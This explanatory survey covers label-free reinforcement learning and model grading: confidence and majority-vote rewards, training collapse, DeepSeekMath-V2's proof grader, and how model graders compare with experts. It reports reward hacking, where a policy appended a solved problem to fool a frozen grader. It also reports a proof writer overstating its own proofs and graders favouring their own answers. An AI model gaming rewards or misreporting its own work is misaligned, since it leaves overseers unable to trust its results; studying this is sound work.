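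The researchers trained a general model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,500 mathematics problems with three different rewards. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Reward | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 (competition maths) | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Known correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
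| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding a model for its own confidence worked slightly worse on mathematics than rewarding it for matching known answers, but better on code, although the training included no code. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the confidence reward covering the whole answer, which encouraged the model to reason at length before writing a program.

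Some of the improvement in these experiments came from learning to answer in a usable form. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B at first produced repetitive nonsense and solved 0.2% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. After training with its own confidence as the reward, it solved 71.1%. Because that reward contains no mathematics, the model must already have had most of the ability it needed, and training made that ability accessible.

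The grader had to change along with the policy. When the researchers measured confidence with a frozen copy of the original model, the policy learned to exploit this after about 100 steps by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer, which the frozen copy could predict with high confidence. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Measuring confidence with the current policy prevented this, and the researchers saw no reward hacking in those runs.

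### Why training without labels collapses

Longer experiments were less encouraging. He and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and compared rewards based on majority votes with rewards based on correct answers. At first, majority votes worked as well or better. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. The team adjusted the training settings for five such rewards, including self-certainty, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

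The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because every additional word lowers the total. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority votes and self-certainty.

He and colleagues explain the collapse with a formula. If p is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, one update can raise it to at most

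p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its previous version. With β set to 1, a share of 40% can grow to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is correct. Training makes the model more certain of its first preference, which helps if that preference was right and entrenches the error if it was wrong.

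The team checked this by training on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding the model for low uncertainty. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of the answer it had preferred at the start. In the other three, its answer changed between right and wrong. Training on six problems where the rewarded answers were mostly wrong still corrected the model's answers to two other problems. The team had picked those two because they were already known to respond well to this kind of training, so the result shows that training on some problems can correct answers to others, but not how often this happens.

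*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces the collapse more directly to the wrong labels. In its experiments, the accuracy of the majority labels fell steadily before performance dropped, and training remained stable when the researchers left out the wrong labels. But finding the wrong labels requires the correct answers, which the method was meant to do without. The paper therefore looks at active label acquisition, in which the developer obtains true answers for selected problems.

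The number of training problems also matters, because an update for one problem changes the same parameters that the model uses for all the others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds that many problems can push the model in a shared direction, and that the collapse grows with the size of the training set. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This fits He and colleagues' finding that training on small sets is safer, and may help explain why TTRL did well on short competition tests. It also makes it less likely that an unlimited supply of unlabelled questions could replace expert labels.

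Researchers have found partial remedies. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when a vote is unreliable, which matched or beat the strongest existing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. This deals with chance variation but not with an error that most of the answers share. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an external tool before the vote, so that a popular wrong answer can lose. Self-verification keeps improving a model where checking is much easier than solving, according to preliminary evidence from He and colleagues. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses self-verification as a reward for mathematical proofs. Both uses of self-verification work because they bring in evidence beyond the model's first preference.

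A developer can also stop training before the collapse, but because the reward keeps rising, someone has to test the policy on problems with known answers to see when to stop. Even methods in which the model writes its own questions need such a test. In R-Zero, which He and colleagues describe, one model is rewarded for inventing problems that leave a second model, the solver, about 50% confident. The solver then trains on the majority vote among its own answers. No person writes the questions or the labels, but only an independent answer key can show whether the solver has improved.

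The table lists what people supplied for the five main methods, apart from the text used in pre-training.

| Method | Guidance for the grader | Prompts and other training data | Final tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 16 principles and some worked examples | 42,496 harmful prompts; 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness | Crowdworkers' comparisons |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | A five-point scale; human rankings used to select 1,630 evaluations | 3,200 requests with answers | Human rankings; the researchers' own comparisons |
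| Kimi K2 | Preference data; general and task-specific rubrics | Problems with checkable answers, some from experts | Benchmarks; public votes |
| TTRL | None | Test questions without answers | Answer keys |
| Intuitor | None | 7,500 mathematics problems without answers | Answer keys and software tests |

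## Can a model's grading of proofs replace expert annotation?

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs and to grade them. Mathematicians scored the proofs at first, but models produced all the labels in the last two rounds of training.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

DeepSeek trained R1 on problems with a checkable final answer, but a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method, and a program that compares answers would give full marks. Many problems also ask for a proof of a stated result, so there is no answer to compare. Shao and colleagues add that models trained on final answers often call a proof valid when it contains obvious errors.

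Lean can check a proof with certainty, but only after someone has written it in formal language. DeepSeek wanted a grader for proofs in ordinary prose, and built it in six steps:

1. DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from an online archive of mathematics contests, and an earlier model wrote and revised proofs for them.
2. Experts scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.
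3. A grader learned by RL to write a critique of each proof and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between the two scores.
4. Experts marked the grader's critiques, again with 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. A second grader learned to predict those marks, a task that the paper calls meta-verification.
6. DeepSeek trained the first grader again, multiplying its reward for the score by the second grader's mark for the critique.

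Experts had to mark the critiques because the reward in step 3 depended on the score alone. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because it assumes its conclusion. The grader could overlook the circular argument, object to a correct inequality, and still receive full reward for predicting 0. Under the new reward it receives nothing, because the second grader gives 0 to a critique that lists only invented faults.

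The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. Some increase in quality was to be expected, because the second grader measured it and the first grader had just trained on the second grader's marks. The quality score also doesn't account for missed errors, because the second grader is instructed to check only the faults listed in a critique and to accept a critique that lists none "even if there are obvious errors".

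Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested the same idea against expert labels at Shanghai AI Laboratory. A grader rewarded only for its verdicts rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs, while one also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1%. This supports DeepSeek's approach, but the test set had only 94 proofs, so the difference is fewer than five proofs.

### Rewarding an accurate self-analysis

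DeepSeek then trained the proof writer with GRPO, starting from the grader's parameters and using the grader's score as the reward. When the writer had to produce a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the grader easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore gave part of the reward for the self-analysis:

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score that the writer gives its own proof, and m is the grader's mark for the self-analysis. An answer in the wrong format gets 0. The formula produces these rewards:

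| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's score for its own proof | Mark for the self-analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | Any | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | Any | 0 |

A failed proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the proof-writing model assesses it accurately, and 0 if the model declares it perfect. Correct proofs receive much more, so the model does best by finding and fixing faults before it answers, rather than by submitting bad proofs and admitting their faults.

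The reward doesn't train the writer to express doubt, though. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. The writer's average reward is 0.60 if it gives itself a 1 and about 0.55 if it gives itself a 0, so it should claim a perfect proof whenever success is more likely than not. The formula also measures honesty by agreement with the grader. If the grader misses an error and gives the proof 1, a writer that reports the error and gives itself a 0 receives 0.76, while one that claims the proof is perfect receives 1.00.

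### How automatic labels took over

As the writer improved, its errors became subtler, and the grader needed new labelled proofs to keep up. Experts took longer and longer to label them. DeepSeek first helped them by supplying several critiques of each proof, then noticed that most of the remaining work was checking whether the faults in those critiques were real. The second grader had been trained to do exactly that. The automatic rule works as follows:

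1. The grader writes n separate critiques of a proof.
2. Whenever a critique reports a fault, the model checks it m times. The critique counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. DeepSeek looks at the critiques that give the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If the checks confirm no faults in any critique, the label is 1.
5. Otherwise the proof is undecided, and DeepSeek discards it or sends it to an expert.

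For example, suppose n is 8 and k is 2. Five critiques report no problems, and three give the proof a score of 0. If the checks confirm two of those three, the label is 0, even though most critiques reported no problems. If they confirm only one, the label is undecided, and if they confirm none, the label is 1.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that majority voting hardly improves a proof grader, whereas rejecting a proof as soon as any check finds a flaw keeps improving it as the number of checks grows. If a grader detects a certain error once in ten readings, 64 readings will almost certainly include one that detects it, but most will miss it, so a majority vote would pass the proof. If the grader can't detect the error at all, the proof will be labelled correct no matter how many critiques the grader writes.

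Shao and colleagues state that quality checks showed the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they do not report the rate of agreement, how many labels the experts checked, or how many proofs were undecided. The undecided proofs were probably the hardest to grade, so even close agreement on the remaining labels would be little evidence that the automatic method can grade such proofs.

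*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related procedure used at Peking University. Three models judged each proof, five times in all, and the team kept only the proofs on which all five judgements agreed. People then checked samples from 30 batches, each with its own combination of problem source, prompting method and proof-writing model. They rejected 12 batches because the automatic labels disagreed too often with their own. In the 18 accepted batches, agreement averaged 94.3%, which overstates agreement across all 30 because batches with low agreement were excluded. The audit took less than 100 hours of expert time, against an estimated 1,200 for labelling every proof by hand. Without it, the team would also have trained on the 12 rejected batches, because the models had been unanimous on those proofs too.

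### Which results did experts mark?

Some of the results in the DeepSeekMath-V2 paper come from DeepSeek's own grader. It scored DeepSeekMath-V2 above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, and it gave the model's proofs of shortlisted Olympiad problems higher scores after the model revised them. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro favours DeepSeekMath-V2, because only DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained on this grader's scores.

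Experts marked the competition results, which are much stronger evidence:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates in North America | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 118 of 120 |

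The best human score on that Putnam was 90. Each result comes from a search in which the model wrote 64 proofs of a problem and 64 critiques of each proof, for a total of 4,096 critiques before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 critiques. Shao and colleagues report that every fully solved problem had a proof that passed, and that on the others the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

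The grader was therefore good enough to pick out correct proofs of very hard problems. But the experts marked only the highest-scoring proof for each of 24 problems, so the results do not measure how often the grader mislabelled the ordinary proofs used in training.

### Attempts to build on it

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) describe DeepSeekMath-V2 as difficult to reproduce because DeepSeek released neither its training data nor its reward functions and needed human judgements at several stages. They used a shorter process to train a model of only four billion parameters. The model first learned to imitate 7,500 of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, then went through RL, with Gemini 3 Pro writing the rubrics and a small OpenAI model grading. It scored 40% on a benchmark of Olympiad-style proofs, or 57% when it could spend much longer on each problem, which is close to Gemini 3 Pro's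 score. No expert graded proofs for this reward, but experts had helped to train DeepSeekMath-V2, whose proofs the model imitated.

NVIDIA's system for the 2026 IMO is closer in scale. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) mostly followed DeepSeek's reward design but set the two weights to 1 and 0, which removes the reward for self-analysis. Their work therefore tests model grading but not the self-analysis reward. The official IMO graders marked the proofs and awarded 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold.

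The system's own grader and a separate panel of models each estimated about 32 points. The whole difference from the official score came from Problems 3 and 6, where the officials gave one point each and the models gave about four in total. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot". The second opinion from other models did not help, and more readings probably would not have helped either, since the system had already collected 16 judgements of each proof during its search and 48 of each finalist.

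Labels can also come from Lean instead of experts. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each step of a proof both as a sentence and as a Lean command. Lean checked the commands in order. Steps before the first failure were labelled "correct", and the failed step and all later steps were labelled "incorrect". The researchers used a second model to try to remove cases where only the formal syntax was wrong. On four of five benchmarks, a small grader trained on the sentences and these labels beat one trained on PRM800K, a large set of human labels.

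That result is promising, but PRM800K covers short solutions to problems with final answers, so the grader trained on Lean's labels also had more relevant training data. Lean's labels contain errors too. In a blind audit, another model disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the failures that seemed to come from the formal language. They kept the two most common kinds of mathematical error, but the auditing model considered 13 of 30 steps flagged for these errors sound.

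### The errors that proof graders make

Kong and colleagues collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts with doctoral training marked each proof and located its errors. The researchers then asked models for a verdict on the proofs, with reasons.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
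| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections rested on poor reasons. DeepSeek's second grader was meant to catch such cases, which a test that counts only verdicts would miss.

GPT-5.5 was too strict with valid proofs, often treating a conventional omission or a choice of notation as an error. Nearly 90% of the invalid proofs it accepted had faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument. GPT-5.5 seldom leaves its own arguments incomplete, so a model that avoids an error in its own proofs may still miss it when grading. Still, models that wrote better proofs generally rejected more of the invalid ones.

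A model's overall pass rate can hide these mistakes. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts spend more than 1,000 hours marking proofs of university-level problems. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs and the experts passed 67.7%, but the rates were close only because the model's errors largely cancelled out: it passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those that they passed. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. The bias also varied by subject. Several models were too generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new, and too harsh in complex analysis, where experts accept routine steps without explanation. A policy trained on such grades would gain more from weak proofs in combinatorics than from good but concise proofs in complex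 analysis.

Grading proofs is harder without a reference solution. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Two experts reached 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. DeepSeek's grader works without a reference solution, but unlike these models it was specially trained for the task.

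Experts make mistakes too, so comparing a model's grades with theirs can underrate a strong grader. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that experts had approved and models had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error that the experts missed in 9 of 20 such cases and a minor error in another 9, while its other 2 objections were baseless. For a much smaller Qwen model, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. A rule like DeepSeek's, which lets a few objections outweigh many approvals, therefore needs a strong grader. *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph-theory proofs, found only moderate agreement between a model judge and experts, but agreement between two of the experts was also only moderate.

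Newer models are better at grading proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 reached 85.4% on a set of human-graded Olympiad solutions, a figure that averages its accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Huang and colleagues found labelling errors in the same set, so the true figure may be higher. Training on expert labels can still help. Kong and colleagues trained a much smaller model on about 2,000 expert annotations and on proofs repaired using the experts' corrections, and had it check every proof eight times. On held-out proofs it scored 82.1 on a measure that combines both kinds of accuracy, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5.

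### What makes proofs suitable, and which fields are similar

A grader can check an Olympiad proof by reading it, because everything needed to judge it is on the page. DeepSeek enforced this by requiring proofs to include a proof of any result cited from a paper. One real gap is enough to invalidate the argument, and a grader can point to the exact line. The grader's critique can then be checked separately, which the automatic labelling rule depends on. There are also thousands of published contest problems to practise on. Research mathematics is less suited to this kind of grading because papers build on earlier results that a grader would have to look up.

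Outside mathematics, computer code is probably the closest match to a proof. A reviewer can point to a faulty line, and running the program can often confirm the fault. Parts of other professional work are similar, such as checking the arithmetic in a tax return or finding contradictory clauses in a contract. In each case, another grader could check a reported fault against the document.

Most medical and legal advice depends on facts outside the text. In the sodium bicarbonate question from the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments, a grader could check the calculation of 780 milliequivalents line by line. Whether 150 is a safer starting dose depends on clinical evidence and on the patient, and if a model is wrong about either, sixty-four of its critiques would not correct the error. A legal opinion may rest on a judgment that a higher court has since overturned, and two competent lawyers can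 disagree about how much weight an argument deserves. A short story can have an obvious fault and still be better than a faultless one, so confirming the fault would not be enough to grade the story.

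## How closely do model graders agree with experts?

No program can check a diet plan or a legal memo the way Lean can check a mathematical proof. To test a model grader on work like this, researchers have it grade answers that experts have also graded, and count how often they agree. The agreement rate depends on how the researchers count, which experts they ask and whose answers are graded.

### Three measures of agreement

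Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. It can make a poor grader look good when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose an expert checks 100 rubric criteria and finds 90 met and 10 unmet. A grader that marks everything as met agrees with the expert on 90 of them. A more careful grader correctly marks 6 of the 10 unmet criteria but wrongly marks 6 of the met ones as unmet, so it also agrees on 90.

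Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement the two graders would reach by chance if each kept its overall share of "met" and "unmet" verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Macro-F1 gives both verdicts equal importance, however rare one of them is. For each verdict, researchers compute

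F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the cases in which both the grader and the expert gave that verdict, FP those in which only the grader did, and FN those in which only the expert did. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "unmet". *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, uses it because plain accuracy can mislead when most criteria fall on one side.

| Grader | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
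|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything as met | 90% | 0 | 0.47 |
| Notices 6 of 10 failures, with 6 false alarms | 90% | 0.49 | 0.74 |

Kappa can also look too low. If two graders each mark 95% of criteria as met and agree on 92% of them, their kappa is only 0.16. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise clinical evidence, reports macro-F1 and another chance-corrected measure alongside kappa for this reason.

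Agreement figures from different measures are not comparable. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reports raw agreement of 75.6%, a kappa of 0.512 and an F1 score of 0.756 for the same two physicians marking the same 911 criteria. Someone who saw only the kappa might think the physicians had agreed about half the time.

### Why compare a grader with other experts?

A model grader that agrees with a physician only 75% of the time might still do as well as a second physician would. Without an answer key, agreement among experts is the best available guide to how much disagreement the task itself produces.

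*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) applies this idea. Three senior physicians in China independently marked the same 159 answers. The researchers compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician decided the cases on which those two disagreed. The researchers would accept the automatic grader if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its margin of error included their average. A grader could therefore pass while scoring somewhat below the average physician.

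A grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, without knowing more than they do. If 80% of physicians would mark a criterion as met and 20% would not, two physicians picked at random agree 68% of the time. A grader that always gives the majority's verdict agrees with a random physician 80% of the time, but it is wrong whenever the majority is wrong.

Agreement scores also depend on whether the comparison is with one expert or a panel. The two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* scored 0.756 against each other but 0.858 and 0.898 against the final verdicts, probably because their labels helped to determine those verdicts. A study gives its grader an advantage if it compares the grader with a panel but each expert with a single colleague.

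### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval allows a comparison across many kinds of work. The professionals who wrote its tasks had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Other experts from the same occupations made the hour-long blind comparisons, but they could sometimes guess where a piece of work came from, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

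Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The researchers offer the grader as a faster, cheaper option but do not consider it "a full substitute" for experts.

In their appendix, a verdict is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement on one comparison is 1 − |H − A|, where H is the expert's verdict and A is the automatic grader's. Opposite preferences therefore score 0, and a tie against a preference scores one half. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so the real range is narrower than 0 to 100%. Measured from 50%, the automatic grader gets about three quarters of the way to the experts' level.

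The five-point gap may also understate the difference in accuracy. Suppose each comparison has two possible outcomes, one of them right, and everyone makes mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong. If p is an expert's accuracy and q is the grader's, then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71, which gives p ≈ 0.82

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.66, which gives q ≈ 0.75

On these assumptions, an expert errs in about 18 comparisons out of 100 and the grader in about 25, which is 40% more. The experts' mistakes lower both agreement figures and so hide part of the gap. The calculation is only an illustration, because GDPval allows ties and real errors are rarely independent. If the grader and the experts both favour smart formatting, for example, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would produce.

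A grader could also reach 75% accuracy in very different ways. It might be slightly less accurate than the experts on all kinds of comparisons, or it might be as accurate as they are on three quarters of the comparisons and no better than chance on the rest.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that their grader agreed less with the experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models, which they link to evidence that models favour their own answers. The grader's agreement with the experts, and the experts' agreement with each other, were highest for weak models, because weak work is easier to tell from a professional's. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably. Some of these required internet access or programming languages other than Python.

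The best model matched or beat the professionals in 47.6% of comparisons in the original study, and in about 74% in a 2026 update by Patwardhan and colleagues. The 66% agreement is based on the earlier models' work, so it may not hold for newer models' work.

*BRIDGE* (2026), a study that predicts how long tasks take people, used GDPval without expert graders. Gemini 3 Pro scored each piece of work from 1 to 5 without seeing the professional's version. The researchers call this "at best a proxy" for expert preferences.

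### HealthBench

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries on HealthBench, which uses GPT-4.1 to grade responses against the physicians' 48,562 criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. *EvidenceAgentBench* reports GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against physicians as 0.709.

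Later studies have tested other graders on the same physicians' labels, with mixed results. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method of building medical models, used 29,511 judgements, each with labels from two to five physicians. The grader Gemma-4-31B reached a macro-F1 of 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians. *JHealthBench-L* found the opposite on a subset of 52 cases, where the physicians scored 0.728 and the graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674. The subset is small, but the reversal shows that the choice of cases can affect whether a grader seems to match physicians.

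All of those 29,511 judgements concern HealthBench's consensus criteria, which The Decoder describes as highly validated. HealthBench also has criteria that each apply to only one conversation. On these, *MeditronFO* found Gemma-4-31B more lenient than GPT-4.1, and the gap varied with the type of criterion, so no single correction could remove it. Labels for the consensus criteria don't show which grader is closer to the physicians on the conversation-specific criteria.

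Training can bring a grader's decisions closer to those of physicians. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compares graders with two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions. One group is made up mostly of residents, who are still in specialist training, and the other of more senior physicians. Qwen3-8B, a small general model, had a macro-F1 of 0.782 against the mostly resident group and 0.771 against the senior group. The grader that the researchers trained reached 0.844 and 0.808. Seniority may not be the cause of the difference between the groups, but a report that a grader agrees with physicians is incomplete unless it identifies which physicians.

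Graders can agree on most criteria and still give the same answer quite different final scores. The two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* gave the same verdict on three quarters of the criteria, yet their scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, nearly a quarter of full marks. A few disagreements on heavily weighted criteria can cause a gap this large.

### Tests in other specialist fields

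An early study found a wider gap than GDPval did between how often a model agrees with experts and how often experts agree with one another. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in its field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four points in both fields, but four points is only one question out of 25.

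The explanations that Szymanski and colleagues collected are more informative than the percentages. The experts objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates and to an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, which one psychologist called "harmful, bad". GPT-4 often overlooked such dangers. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts preferred plain language and no more detail than the client needed. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about current graders. But for any grader, approving dangerous advice lowers the agreement rate no more than a difference in taste does.

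Newer studies cover other kinds of expertise. *SteuerLLM* (2026) tests answers to German tax law examinations. Human graders often disagreed with one another about individual statements in those answers, but a model's marks closely followed their average. Across 59 statements, the rank correlation was 0.718, so the model and the average human mark put roughly 86% of pairs in the same order. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) compares several graders with human evaluators on 1,200 student answers. Agreement varied systematically with how demanding the question was, which a single figure for the whole examination would have hidden.

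RAND, a research organisation, measured the size of graders' errors instead of their rate of agreement. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) used four sets of answers that experts had marked: school pupils' essays, explanations of biology techniques, attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and replies to harmful requests. Each grader's error was its average distance from the experts' mark, as a share of the marking scale. The table shows GPT-4.1's errors when it received the whole rubric in one prompt and when it applied smaller criteria separately.

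| Answers | Whole rubric at once | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| Biology explanations | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 |

The whole rubric worked at least as well every time, much as overall scoring worked best in the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments. This is weaker evidence against separate criteria than it seems, because another model wrote the smaller criteria for the essays and harmful requests, and the weights for them came from artificial examples. The separate items for the biology explanations came from the original marking lists, and using them one at a time helped the smaller models, reducing Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155.

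Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts. Three administrative assistants marked essays and three research assistants marked biology answers. GPT-4.1 came closer to the experts' marks on the essays, and its small lead in biology could have been due to chance. Its grading cost less than a thousandth as much. The researchers call the comparison preliminary and recommend checking a grader against experts in the field before using it. Their results support replacing untrained markers with a model, but matching experts is harder. The researchers tested only older models, none of which reason at length.

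### Do graders favour their own answers?

GPT-4.1 and o3, another OpenAI model, outscored physicians on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. If graders favour their own answers or those of related models, such scores are too high. But a model might also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of model judges, discusses how hard it is to separate the two explanations.

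Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated them by comparing different judges' opinions of the same answer. Eight models from four developers answered 620 questions that physicians had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. The measure of bias is

average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

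If the other graders rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 2. The answer's quality cancels out because all the graders rank the same text.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias remained when Ansari and colleagues removed the marking criteria, and it shrank slightly when they revealed which model had written each answer, so the models did not need to know an answer was theirs to favour it. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients. The researchers compared the models with one another, not with physicians. It is unlikely, though, that all eight models favoured their own answers because each was the only one to recognise a real strength in them.

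Clear criteria leave less room for such a preference but do not remove it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether pieces of code would pass tests whose results were already known. GPT-5 was right about 97% of the tests, but when code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say wrongly that it had passed if the code was its own as if it came from an unrelated model. Part of this gap arose because a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot. When the researchers compared code of similar difficulty, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of four groups, and GPT-5 made no such errors on its own code in the easiest group.

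On HealthBench, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by more than 4 points out of 100, relative to how it scored other models' answers. A small Gemma model overrated its own by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no strong preference. Pombal and colleagues had no physicians' verdicts for these answers and used a majority vote of five models as the reference. The bias was larger for criteria that describe faults, and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals. It is therefore strong when a developer uses a model to penalise dangerous omissions in its own answers.

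Using a panel of graders from different model families reduced models' bias towards themselves in these experiments but did not eliminate it. The bias was strongest when graders chose between two answers, which is how GDPval's grader works.

### Are the experts right?

All these comparisons treat the expert's label as correct. If experts are right 82% of the time, as in the GDPval calculation, a perfect grader would agree with an expert only 82% of the time and would be marked wrong on the rest. Graders have been right where experts were wrong in practice too, as when GPT-5 found errors in proofs that experts had approved.

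Wrong labels can accumulate even in test sets written by specialists, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used such an agent and independent experts to audit the exam's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's developers responded with their own review, in which experts disputed about 18% of the answers in a health-related subset. The figure rose to 25% when one expert's disagreement was enough to count an answer as disputed, a rule closer to the audit's.

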